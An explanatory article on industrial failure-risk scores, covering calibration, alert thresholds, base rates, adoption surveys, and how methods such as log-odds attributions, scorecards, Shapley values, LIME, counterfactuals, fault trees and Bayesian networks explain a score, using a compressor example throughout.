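# Explaining Industrial Risk Scores to the People Who Act on Them

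## Risk scores in industry and the decisions they inform

An industrial risk score is a number that a model assigns to a machine, site or situation to express how likely a harmful event is within a stated period. The event may be a seized bearing, a leaking pipe or a fire in a substation. The model may be a spreadsheet that adds up points or a machine-learning system trained on years of breakdown records. Firms use these scores because they own far more equipment than their staff can watch closely. The scores help staff decide which pump or pole to inspect first and whether it can safely stay in service until then.

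Users of a risk score need to know which event it covers. The companies that run Britain's local electricity networks are revising a common scoring method. The draft from their trade body, the Energy Networks Association (2026), counts everything from a minor early fault to total breakdown as a failure if the equipment's own condition caused it, so a digger cutting through a cable does not count. *Pipeline Risk Modeling* (2020), published by the US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), lists three definitions of failure, ranging from a part that has become unreliable to an actual release of gas or liquid. A 2% chance of failure can therefore mean very different things depending on the definition used.

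The word "risk" is similarly confusing. PHMSA uses it to mean likelihood multiplied by consequence, but a risk score as defined above covers only likelihood. A pump whose failure would cause a drip can therefore have the same score as one whose failure would cause a fire, even though the two call for quite different responses.

### What goes into a score, and who acts on it

Most scores draw on some mix of sensor readings, inspections and maintenance history. Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, trained models to judge how worn one engine component was in a fleet of 33,641 Scania trucks. They had running counters and usage histograms from on-board sensors, eight facts about each truck's build (such as engine type and wheel configuration), and workshop repair records. The sensor readings should only rise, because wear accumulates,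 but some dropped sharply and stayed down, which can happen after a software update or a lost data connection. The researchers wrote a script to correct these drops before training, because they would otherwise have affected the scores as if they reflected the engine's condition.

Inspections matter more for equipment that carries few sensors, such as a wooden pole. The British calculation begins with age. For a transformer, it adjusts the normal life for location and workload, then uses an exponential curve to set an initial "health score". The scale runs from 0.5 to 10, and age alone cannot raise a transformer's score above 5.5. Inspection findings (oil leaks, rust) and test results (electrical discharge in the insulation, gases dissolved in the oil) then raise or lower the score, and a company may add a correction for a make with a poor record. Companies do not have to collect every input,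 so two identical transformers can have different scores because only one owner tested the oil.

The people who act on a risk score work on different timescales. A control-room operator has minutes or hours, and can reduce the load on a machine, switch to a spare or stop it. A maintenance planner schedules inspections and repairs over days and weeks, depending on the available crews and parts. The site manager makes the decisions that are most expensive or hardest to undo, such as shutting down or evacuating the plant. These are consequential actions, meaning actions with serious or hard-to-reverse effects on safety, supply or people. Continuing to operate can be just as consequential, although people rarely think of it as a decision.

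### Probabilities and rankings

Some risk scores are probabilities, while others only rank items by risk. A user can easily mistake one for the other because both appear as numbers on a screen.

Pipeline operators have relied heavily on index models, in which staff assign points to the features of a pipeline segment and add them up, sometimes with weights. In an example from PHMSA's 2017 slides, a segment gets 8 points for shallow cover, 6 for a wrinkle bend (a bend with creases in the pipe wall), 3 for a coating in fair condition and 4 for moderate soil. The total of 21 has no unit, and the scoring rules do not consistently follow the laws of probability. PHMSA's 2020 guide warns that a segment with a score of 70 ranks higher than one with a score of 35 but does not carry twice the risk.

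A planner can pick the first ten segments to inspect from a ranking alone. Deciding whether any of them needs inspecting this year, or whether an expensive repair is worth the money, requires an estimate of how much risk there is. PHMSA therefore accepts index models for setting priorities but wants further analysis before operators use them to weigh costs against benefits or to set inspection intervals. It encourages operators to move to models with outputs in real units, such as failures per year, and argues that these need not require more data. In 2020, only a minority of operators had used such models in their safety programmes.

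A ranking can be turned into a probability if someone defines the conversion. The British health score uses an arbitrary scale, but the method defines a curve for each type of equipment that converts the score into a yearly probability of failure. At a score of 5.5, the probability is about twice that of a new asset, and at 10 it is ten times that of a new asset. The probability therefore rises about fivefold between 5.5 and 10, although the score less than doubles. Anyone who assumes the score is proportional to the probability of failure will underestimate how likely the worst equipment is to fail.

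### A compressor at 23%

Suppose a model gives one of a firm's compressors a risk score of 23%, the probability that it will break down within the next seven days. The average across the firm's compressors is 1.8%. The firm inspects any compressor with a score of 10% or more, so this one is due for inspection. Some methods divide the 23% among inputs such as vibration and temperature, but the number itself needs some interpretation first.

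People can take a score of 23% at face value only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In that case, about 23 of every hundred compressor-weeks with that score end in a breakdown. Most do not, so a week without a breakdown does not prove that the score was wrong.

Calibration is a property of many scores taken together, and a calibrated model can still be useless. If 1.8% of compressor-weeks end in breakdown, a model that gave every compressor a score of 1.8% every week would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose which one to inspect. Conversely, doubling every score would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking unchanged. Checking calibration also takes many cases. If the true rate is 23%, a sample of 100 compressor-weeks could easily show anything from about 15% to 31% by chance. The check gets harder once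 the firm acts on its scores, because when a repaired compressor keeps running, the firm can't tell whether it would have broken down without the repair.

The firm's 10% is a threshold, the score at which it acts. An alert on a machine that would have run on without trouble is a false alarm. A breakdown with no alert before it is a missed event. A lower threshold buys fewer missed events at the price of more false alarms, and the right place for it depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that a missed event costs M, a false alarm costs F, and correct calls cost nothing. With a calibrated probability p, an alert is worth raising when

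p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

A threshold of 10% thus makes sense if a missed breakdown costs nine times as much as a needless inspection. The ratio can be much higher. In the cost table that Dimidov and colleagues used for the Scania trucks, passing a worn component as healthy costs between 200 and 500, depending on how worn it is, while flagging a healthy one costs between 7 and 10. Those costs imply thresholds of roughly 2% to 3.4%. At thresholds this low, most alerts are likely to be false, but the fleet is still better off with them.

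### Why most alerts are false

When failures are rare, even a good model raises many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 machine-weeks (one machine running for one week) end in failure. A model that catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other machine-weeks would raise 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 49 | 65 |
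| No alert | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 65 alerts, 16 are right, or about one in four. The trouble lies in the base rate, the share of all machine-weeks that end in failure, which here is 2%. Trouble-free weeks outnumber failures by 49 to one, so a small error rate among them generates more alerts than a high success rate among the failures. In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of failures that the model catches and f the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are right is

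hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

With only 2 failures in 1,000 machine-weeks, the same model would be right about once in 32 alerts.

An alert that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the example, the probability of failure is 2% before the model is consulted, about 25% after an alert and about 0.4% without one. Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure, because the model gets 947 of the 1,000 machine-weeks right and a model that never raised an alert would get 980. For the Scania trucks, Dimidov and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the five levels of wear so that the rare levels count as much as the common one. Giving every truck the same level would score 0.20. The three families of model they compared averaged 0.24 to 0.25 on the test trucks, which suggests how hard it can be to identify a failing part from real sensor data.

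When a model is calibrated, the share of its alerts that prove right equals the average score of the machines it flags. The compressor's 23% is therefore a fairly ordinary score for an alert from a model like the one in the table. The person who receives it can expect that about three in four such machines would have got through the week anyway.

### How widely firms use risk scores

Good figures are scarce, because most surveys ask about something broader. For Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council's *The Safety Shift* (2026), a software company and a US safety charity surveyed 1,053 American safety leaders in February and March 2026. The results came out in April, and the trade press took them up again in November. Some 20% of respondents reported extensive use of AI in their safety programmes, 62% moderate or limited use, and 16% pilots or exploration. Only 2% reported none. A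 later analysis of the same answers, Wolters Kluwer's *Evaluating AI adoption for EHS across US industries* (2026), puts energy and chemicals, oil and gas, manufacturing and information technology in the lead. ("EHS" is the trade's abbreviation for environment, health and safety.)

These numbers are a poor measure of how widely risk scores are used. They include AI that has nothing to do with predicting failures, and they can leave out scores that involve no AI, such as a pipeline index. Cority's *The State of AI In EHS & Sustainability* (2026) summarises a survey of 109 companies in which 94% used AI tools. Most of the companies were at an early stage and used the tools to summarise regulations or draft procedures. Predictive risk modelling was still rare.

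The closest figures to actual risk scoring come from a 2024 survey of 500 employers in safety-sensitive industries. The National Safety Council's fact sheet on the survey, *Predictive Analytics*, reports that 20% were using predictive analytics for safety, 16% were trying it out and 29% were considering it. Results from surveys of maintenance departments vary more. Reliamag's *Predictive Maintenance Adoption Rates*, which compares such surveys, lists about 27% of respondents using predictive maintenance in a 2025 survey by the software firm MaintainX and about 51% in a 2018 survey by the magazine *Plant Engineering*. The two surveys asked different people, so the gap is not evidence of a decline. MaintainX's 2026 survey found that 58% of maintenance teams were using AI, but for all sorts of purposes.

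Probably about one in five American employers in hazardous work use risk scores, though this estimate is quite uncertain. In some industries, every company uses them. For example, the companies that hold the fourteen licences to distribute electricity in Great Britain all use a common method to report the condition of their equipment to the energy regulator. The Energy Networks Association issued a draft of the method on their behalf.

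### The case for showing the working

Safety leaders are adopting AI but worry about it. In the survey by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council, 51% were concerned that people would rely on AI in place of their own judgement, and 38% about a lack of transparency in how it reaches decisions. A popular remedy is to show people how the AI reached its answer, on the assumption that they will then keep using their own judgement. In a careful version of this idea, Shah (2026) argues in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* that human reviewers need manageable workloads and the evidence behind each flag to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

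The general claim is that explaining how a risk score was reached keeps people in charge of consequential actions. People are in charge only if they have human authority, which is the real power to take, refuse, delay or reverse an action, with the information and time to use it. Signing a form does not give them that authority. Leaving aside any legal duty to explain a score, the argument for this claim depends on all four of its premises.

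1. **The factors shown produced the score.** If the compressor's screen lists vibration as the largest contributing factor, the vibration reading did in fact raise the score, and by about the amount on the screen.
2. **The factors bear on what to do.** Knowing that vibration raised the score helps the operator or planner choose between inspecting the compressor, reducing its load and letting it run.
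3. **People use the factors to tell right scores from wrong ones.** With the list in front of them, they follow the 23% more often when it is sound and reject it more often when, say, a loose sensor is behind it.
4. **People can act on that judgement.** Someone who concludes that the compressor should stop can stop it, and someone who concludes that the alert is mistaken can keep it running.

In the third premise, a score is "wrong" in the sense that matters to the person deciding, which is that the evidence available at the time supports a clearly different probability. The outcome alone can't settle this, since a score of 23% is compatible with both a breakdown and a week without one. If the vibration sensor has worked loose and the compressor's true chance of failure is close to the fleet's 1.8%, then 23% was wrong on Monday morning, even if the machine breaks down on Friday for an unrelated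 reason.

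## How a score is divided among contributing factors

An attribution divides one risk score among the model's inputs by a stated method. An input that moved the score up or down is a contributing factor. The amounts are measured from a baseline, a reference case such as the average machine in the fleet. The compressor's baseline is the fleet average of 1.8%, so an attribution of its 23% score divides about 21 percentage points among the inputs. Attribution is easiest when the model works by addition, because the attribution is then the list of numbers the model added.

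### Adding up in log-odds

Models that build a probability by addition usually do it in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% probability means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)), or in reverse, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

A 50% probability has log-odds of 0, and anything less likely has negative log-odds. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a model can add any number of contributions without producing a probability above 100% or below 0%.

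Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a borrower whose probability of default rises from 10% to 20% when the lender learns one more fact. This multiplies the odds by 2.25, which adds 0.81 to the log-odds. Adding the same 0.81 would raise a machine's risk from 1.8% to only about 4%.

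Suppose the compressor's model starts from a baseline of −4.0 and adds four contributions.

| | Log-odds | Running total | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −4.0 | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| High vibration | +1.6 | −2.4 | 8.3% |
| High discharge temperature | +0.9 | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Overdue maintenance | +0.7 | −0.8 | 31.0% |
| Recent seal replacement | −0.4 | −1.2 | 23.1% |

The contributions in the second column account for the whole score, and they don't depend on the order of the rows. Vibration adds 1.6 wherever it is listed, which multiplies the odds of a breakdown by about five.

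In percentage points, however, a factor's contribution depends on the order in which the factors are counted. If vibration is counted first, as in the table, it raises the probability from 1.8% to 8.3%, or 6.5 points. If it is counted after the other three factors, it raises the probability from 5.7% to 23.1%, or 17.4 points. Both figures are correct. They differ because a given step in log-odds changes the probability much more at 20% than at 2%. Likewise, the seal replacement lowers the probability by 0.6 points if it is counted first and by 7.9 points if it is counted last.

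A screen that shows "vibration: +6.5 points" omits information the reader needs. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* recommends explaining the log-odds rather than the probability, because probabilities do not generally add.

That 2023 paper is about tracing faults to their causes, but its advice applies equally to risk scores. Few control-room operators think in log-odds, though, so multipliers are a reasonable compromise: vibration multiplies the compressor's odds by 5, temperature by 2.5, overdue maintenance by 2 and the new seal by 0.67.

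### Scorecards and additive models

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its score. The simplest kind is the points-based scorecard. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) illustrates it with a score for the risk of stroke. A patient gets 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and 2 points for an earlier stroke. A table converts the total into a risk, from 1.9% at 0 points to 18.2% at 6. The first point adds 0.9 percentage points of risk and the sixth adds 5.7, but each adds roughly 0.4 to the log-odds.

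Unlike the points in the pipeline index, a scorecard's points are log-odds in rounded form, so a table can convert them into probabilities.

The compressor's model can also become a scorecard. If each point equals 0.4 in log-odds, vibration gets 4 points, temperature 2, overdue maintenance 2 and the new seal −1. The total is 7 points, or 2.8 in log-odds, which gives 23% as before. The result matches partly by luck, because the rounding errors for temperature and maintenance happen to cancel. Rounding makes these two factors look equally important, though their real contributions are 0.9 and 0.7. On a machine where only the temperature was high, its rounding error would remain. Ustun and Rudin warn that rounding can damage a model's calibration, and their method searches for the best whole-number points instead of rounding afterwards.

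A scorecard treats a reading as either high or not. A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that turns one reading into a contribution. Suppose the compressor's vibration curve is zero at the fleet average of 3 mm/s and rises by 0.4 for each mm/s above that. The compressor vibrates at 7 mm/s, which gives the +1.6 in the table. An engineer can plot the curve and check whether it makes physical sense.

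Some risks appear only when factors combine, so many of these models add terms for pairs of inputs, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ). A popular version, the explainable boosting machine, learns its curves from large numbers of small decision trees. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses one for wind farms. A curve can be accurate and fully visible and still make no sense to an expert, so the paper proposes training the most accurate model first and then removing or adding terms on expert advice, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

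The usual objection to interpretable models, that they predict less well, applies much more to rules written by experts than to additive models learned from data. In their review, *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, Hamilton and Ali (2025) found that deep learning is generally more accurate than expert rules, which tend to produce many false alarms. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) reports that additive models perform on a par with leading boosting methods, provided that the additive structure suits the problem. For an ordinary table of sensor readings, a firm should probably try an additive model before it uses one that nobody can follow.

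Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, note that any model can be written as an additive one if the terms of the sum may involve every input at once. The sum helps a reader only when each term involves one input, or perhaps two or three.

### The Shapley value

An opaque model is too complex to follow, so a second method has to identify the factors that contribute to its score. The most widely used is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In a risk model, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the difference between the score and the baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*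 (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on earlier uses of the idea in machine learning and gave it the name engineers now use, SHAP.

A separate model uses two sensors, one for vibration and one for temperature. It gives a 2% probability of failure when neither reading is raised, 6% when only vibration is, 5% when only temperature is, and 23% when both are. Vibration adds 4 percentage points if it is counted first (from 2% to 6%) and 18 if it is counted second (from 5% to 23%). Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 11 points. Temperature adds 3 points if counted first and 17 if counted second, so its Shapley value is 10 points. The two values add up to the full 21-point increase from 2% to 23%.

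With more inputs there are more orders to average over. If v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known, the share of input i among n inputs is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The second bracket is what input i adds to that set. The first is the probability that exactly those inputs come before i in a random order.

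The case for this formula rests on four axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out as follows:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the score minus the baseline.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always have the same effect get the same share.
- **Dummy:** an input that never changes the output gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two models' outputs, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two models.

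Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total satisfies all four axioms. The axioms concern fairness in sharing out a total, but a maintenance planner usually wants to know how much the score would fall if a reading returned to normal. In the two-sensor model, 14 of the 21 points appear only when both readings are raised, and the formula gives half of them to each sensor. If the temperature returned to normal, the score would fall by 17 points, from 23% to 6%, but someone who sees a share of 10 points for temperature might expect it to fall by only 10. An additive model with a pair term would have listed 4 points for vibration, 3 for temperature and 14 for the combination, which is much harder to misread.

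Bordt and von Luxburg proved that Shapley values exactly recover the terms of an additive model, in which the inputs do not interact. The formula therefore returns the same +1.6, +0.9, +0.7 and −0.4 for the log-odds of the four-factor compressor. For its probability, the formula averages each factor's contribution over all 24 orders in which the factors can be added. This gives 12.0 percentage points to vibration, 7.2 to temperature, 5.7 to overdue maintenance and −3.6 to the new seal, for a total of 21.3.

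An exact calculation needs the model's output for every possible set of inputs. Four inputs have 16 sets, and 20 have more than a million. The Scania truck data has over a hundred inputs. Software therefore estimates the shares from a sample of sets or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. One shortcut gives exact answers quickly for models built from decision trees.

### What the formula leaves open

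The axioms determine how to divide the total only once the analyst has defined v(S). A model normally needs a value for every input, so the analyst must choose how to fill in the inputs left out of S. They can borrow readings from reference machines or average over machines that share the known readings. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same result only when the inputs are independent. On a compressor, heat and vibration often rise together, so borrowing readings may mean scoring combinations that no real machine shows.

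The choice of reference case can also change which factor ranks first. If the two-sensor model's reference case is a machine that already vibrates, the baseline is 6% and temperature gets all 17 remaining points. Sudjianto and Burakov found a similar effect in a simulation of credit decisions. One applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available credit. The missed payments were the largest factor when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed. Credit use came first when the same model compared the same applicant with those who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average. A compressor's factors could also rank differently depending on whether it is compared with the whole fleet or with others of the same age on the same duty, so a factor list should name its baseline.

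How a score is divided also depends on the scale used for the model's output. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, calculated Shapley values for a single model's log-odds, its probability and its yes-or-no decision. The three sets of values could differ on which input mattered most, and even on whether an input had raised or lowered the output. For instance, an input at its average contributes nothing to the log-odds, but it can contribute to the probability, because learning that a reading is average rules out the extremes. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives a practical reason to prefer log-odds, which is that the probability scale squeezes the contributions together when a model's probabilities are extreme. Working in log-odds is a standard setting in the SHAP software and needs no extra runs of the model.

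The baseline for an average machine also depends on whether the firm averages log-odds or probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example with two equally likely cases, whose log-odds are 0 and 4. The average log-odds are 2, which converts to a probability of 88%, while the average of the two probabilities is 74%. A baseline taken from average log-odds may therefore not match the failure rate in the firm's records.

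Duplicate sensors can change which factor ranks first. Suppose the compressor has two vibration sensors on the same bearing, which always agree, and the model relies on both equally. The attribution then splits vibration's +1.6 into two entries of +0.8, and temperature, at +0.9, moves to the top of the list. Grouping inputs that measure the same thing fixes this. Sudjianto and Burakov group a borrower's balance, credit limit and utilisation, since utilisation is the balance divided by the credit limit.

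### Local approximation and counterfactuals

A different approach is to copy the opaque model with a simple one that only has to be right near the case in hand. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". For the compressor it would work like this:

1. Create many variants of the compressor's readings by changing some of them.
2. Run the opaque model on each variant and record the score.
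3. Give more weight to the variants that are closest to the real readings.
4. Fit a simple model to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs.
5. Read the factors off the simple model.

In the form that Lundberg and Lee give, the simple model g is the one that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L is the squared gap between g and the opaque model f across the variants, π holds the closeness weights, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

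With its other inputs unchanged, the compressor would score 16.8% at 6 mm/s and 31.0% at 8 mm/s. A simple model fitted to that range would add about 7 percentage points for each mm/s of vibration. This rate works well for small changes but poorly for large ones. At that rate, lowering vibration from 7 mm/s to the fleet average of 3 mm/s would cut the score by 28 points, to below zero, whereas the actual score at 3 mm/s is 5.7%.

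LIME's result also depends on how near a variant has to be to count as close. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are rules of thumb, and that the resulting contributions need not add up to the score. They found weights that make the same kind of fitting yield Shapley values. The two methods still differ, however. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a Shapley value does not describe how the model behaves near a given case, although people often assume that it does.

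A counterfactual explanation reports a change that would have produced a different result, rather than dividing the score among factors. For example, an operator might ask how low the compressor's vibration would have to be for its score to fall below the firm's 10% threshold. In an additive model, this can be calculated directly. A probability of 10% is −2.2 in log-odds. The compressor's baseline and the contributions of its other factors add up to −2.8, so vibration must contribute less than 0.6. Each mm/s above the average of 3 adds 0.4, so the reading would have to be below 4.5 mm/s.

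The arithmetic is even simpler on a scorecard. A compressor with 7 points has to lose at least 3, because it needs 4 or fewer to get under 10%. *FasterRisk* (2022) describes such counterfactuals as "often trivial to compute" and counts this among the advantages of scorecards. With an opaque model, software has to search for an answer by trying different inputs.

Usually, more than one set of changes would lower the score enough. Catching up on the compressor's maintenance would bring it to 13.0%, and a normal discharge temperature would bring it to 10.9%. Neither is enough alone, but together they would bring it to 5.7%. Someone has to decide whether the explanation should prefer the fewest changes, the smallest ones or those that a crew can make. These figures describe only how the model calculates the score, and a loose sensor that read 4.5 mm/s would lower it as much as a repaired bearing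 would. Determining whether changing a factor would make the machine safer requires other evidence about causes.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers were explaining risk estimates long before machine learning, using models built from the contributing factors. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. An OR gate means any one of the failures below it is enough to cause the event above it, and an AND gate means all of them have to happen.

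Suppose a compressor breaks down if its bearing fails, or if its cooling and automatic shutdown both fail. Let the yearly probabilities be 1% for the bearing, 4% for the cooling and 5% for the shutdown, all independent. The AND gate gives the probability that the cooling and shutdown both fail, which is 4% × 5% = 0.2%. The OR gate gives the total probability of a breakdown, which is 1 − (0.99 × 0.998), or about 1.2%, so most of the risk comes from the bearing. The tree can also be used to calculate the effect of a new finding. If a test reveals that the shutdown doesn't work, the total rises to about 5%, and the cooling becomes the main concern.

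An engineer put these factors in the fault tree, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. This also means that the tree omits any failure the engineer did not think of, and its probabilities stay the same until someone updates them. Some systems combine the two approaches. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an oil tanker's seawater cooling system that used fault trees alongside an algorithm that matches live readings to known fault patterns.

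A Bayesian network handles evidence better than an ordinary additive model because it can discount a warning sign once another cause explains it. The network is a diagram whose arrows link conditions such as bearing wear to signs such as vibration, with a table of probabilities for each link. Suppose 2% of compressors have a worn bearing and 5% have a loose vibration sensor, independently of each other, and that the vibration reading is high if either is true and normal otherwise. About 6.9% of compressors then have a high reading, including the 2% with a worn bearing, so a high reading raises the probability of wear from 2% to 29%. If a technician then finds that the sensor is loose, the reading no longer counts as evidence of wear, and the probability drops back to 2%. A factor list from an additive model would still show the high vibration as a reason for concern.

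The simplest such network, known as naive Bayes, has one fault and several signs, and assumes the signs are independent once it is known whether the fault is present. The score is again a sum in log-odds. If vibration like the compressor's occurs in 40% of the weeks before a breakdown and 8% of other weeks, it is five times as common before a breakdown and contributes ln 5, or 1.6. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that these contributions differ from the model's Shapley values only by a shift that is the same for every case. The independence assumption is the weak point, because a second sensor on the same bearing would add another 1.6 without providing any new information.

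Two methods can rank the same factors differently without either being wrong, because they answer different questions.

| Method | Question | Answer in the examples above |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard or additive model | Which numbers did the model add up? | Vibration added 1.6 to the log-odds |
| Shapley value | What does each input add, averaged over every order of counting? | Vibration accounts for 12.0 of 21.3 points |
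| LIME | How does the score respond to small changes from here? | About 7 points per mm/s of vibration |
| Counterfactual | What would bring the score under the threshold? | Vibration of 4.5 mm/s |
| Fault tree | Which combinations of failures lead to a breakdown? | The bearing alone, or cooling and shutdown together |
| Bayesian network | How likely is each fault, given the evidence so far? | Wear is 29% likely, or 2% if the sensor is loose |

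### A frigate's turbine and a fleet of trucks

Two recent applications show what these lists look like in practice. *Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and Iakovidis, 2026) used simulator data to train a neural network to detect wear in a naval frigate's gas turbine, including the compressor that feeds it air. Given one degraded compressor and one healthy one, the network ranked the degraded one as more likely to be degraded about 99% of the time.

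For one degraded compressor, the three leading factors were the air pressure at the compressor (0.72), the exhaust pressure (0.55) and the fuel flow (0.26). Each number measures how sharply the network's output changes when that input changes slightly, so the numbers are not shares of a score and need not add up to a fixed total. The method also discards their signs, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the fuel flow was too high or too low. The researchers consider their explanations consistent with earlier findings that fouling raises fuel consumption, yet the degraded example had a lower fuel flow than the healthy one (1.762 against 1.828 kg/s).

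The second part of the explanation is easier to use. The system fits a small decision tree to the network's outputs for similar cases. This is a local approximation that uses rules instead of a weighted sum. One rule was that if the exhaust pressure is low, the compressor is degraded. "Low" means 1.0475 to 1.0505 bar, and the degraded and healthy examples differed by only 0.002 bar. A simulator can resolve a difference that small, but a pressure gauge on a working ship might not.

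*Explainable Predictive Condition-based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Systems using Fuzzy Logic* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, used the same simulated data, which cover 11,934 combinations of wear and ship speed. It explained a degraded compressor at a much lower engine setting. Its rules involved the temperature of the air leaving the compressor and the speed of the gas generator, but not exhaust pressure. The networks were not identical, so the engine setting may not fully explain the difference. Still, a crew that learned the warning signs from one explanation could easily look for the wrong ones at another speed.

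The truck study used data from real vehicles. Dimidov and colleagues applied SHAP to their chosen model, which combined many decision trees, and ranked the inputs by the average size of their contributions across the fleet. The most influential input was "time_step", which marks when a truck's latest reading was taken. Sensor readings with labels such as "397_31" and "459_19" came next, along with two facts about the truck's build. A mechanic could not act on this list because the published data use codes in place of sensor names. A fleet-wide ranking also does not explain any one truck's score, since an input with a large average effect may have had almost none on that truck.

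High values of time_step, the leading factor, pushed trucks towards the healthy class, and medium-to-low values pushed them towards imminent failure. This is also odd, because one would expect wear to build up with time. A possible reason is that only trucks whose component had survived that long have long records.

The model placed 3,052 of the 5,045 test trucks in the class closest to failure. Only 51 of them belonged there, and another 73 had less wear. The remaining 2,928 were healthy, so about 96% of the explanations for these alerts would have listed reasons to expect failure in a healthy truck.

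## Whether the factors shown really produced the score

A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced a score, even if the score is wrong or the reasons look odd. If the Scania model flagged a healthy truck mainly because of its time_step value, a faithful explanation would list time_step first, even though oil pressure would make more sense to a mechanic.

People easily confuse faithfulness with three other qualities. An explanation is plausible if an expert finds it believable, stable if it stays much the same when the calculation is repeated, and complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. A program could achieve all three without examining how the model produced the score. For example, it could divide the compressor's 21 points above the baseline into 50% for vibration, 30% for temperature and 20% for overdue maintenance, and use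 the same split for every other machine. Engineers would probably accept the result, the proportions would never vary, and the total would always be right.

In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness and plausibility separately. They trained neural networks on recordings of an industrial wood planer running normally. Each network reconstructs a ten-second clip, and the size of its error is the anomaly score. To test faithfulness, the researchers took the moments that an explanation highlighted, replaced them with the network's reconstruction, which is close to normal sound, and scored the clip again. A large drop meant that the highlighted moments had driven the original score. To test plausibility, they compared the highlighted moments with the intervals that experts had marked in 46 recordings.

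A map of the network's errors did best on the faithfulness test, while a map of how sensitive the score was to each part of the sound matched the experts' markings best. The error map had an advantage, since the anomaly score is the average of the numbers on it. The two tests also overlapped, because one version of the faithfulness test replaced only seconds that the experts had marked.

### Two sensors that always agree

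Suppose the compressor has two temperature sensors, A and B, on the same discharge pipe. They always agree, but the model uses only A. As described earlier, there are two ways to fill in an absent reading. Borrowing it from other machines breaks the link between the sensors and gives what researchers call interventional Shapley values. Averaging over machines that share the known readings keeps the link and gives conditional (or observational) Shapley values.

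If the link between the sensors' readings is broken, B gets no credit, because changing its reading never changes the score. If the link is kept, B's reading reveals A's, so whichever sensor is counted first adds the full 0.9 to the log-odds and leaves nothing for the other. Averaging over the two orders gives each sensor 0.45.

| Contribution to the log-odds | Link broken | Link kept |
|---|---|---|
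| High vibration | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| High temperature, sensor A | +0.9 | +0.45 |
| High temperature, sensor B | 0 | +0.45 |
| Overdue maintenance | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Recent seal replacement | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | +2.8 | +2.8 |

Both columns are complete, but they rank different factors second, temperature in one and overdue maintenance in the other. Only the column with the link broken is faithful to what produced this score. A technician who doubts the score and has time to check only one temperature sensor needs that column. If A reads too high and the gas is at a normal temperature, the score should be 10.9%, while a fault in B would leave it at 23.1%. An engineer who wants to remove A would learn more from the other column, which shows that B carries the same information and could replace A in a new model.

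A sensor the model doesn't use gets less credit the more loosely it tracks one the model does use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example with two on-off inputs, only one of which the model uses. When both are on and the calculation preserves the correlation between them, the unused input gets half the credit if the two always match, 40% if they match nine times in ten, and none if they match only half the time.

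In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in health records. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. It did not use body mass index, but body mass index still received credit when they kept the links between factors.

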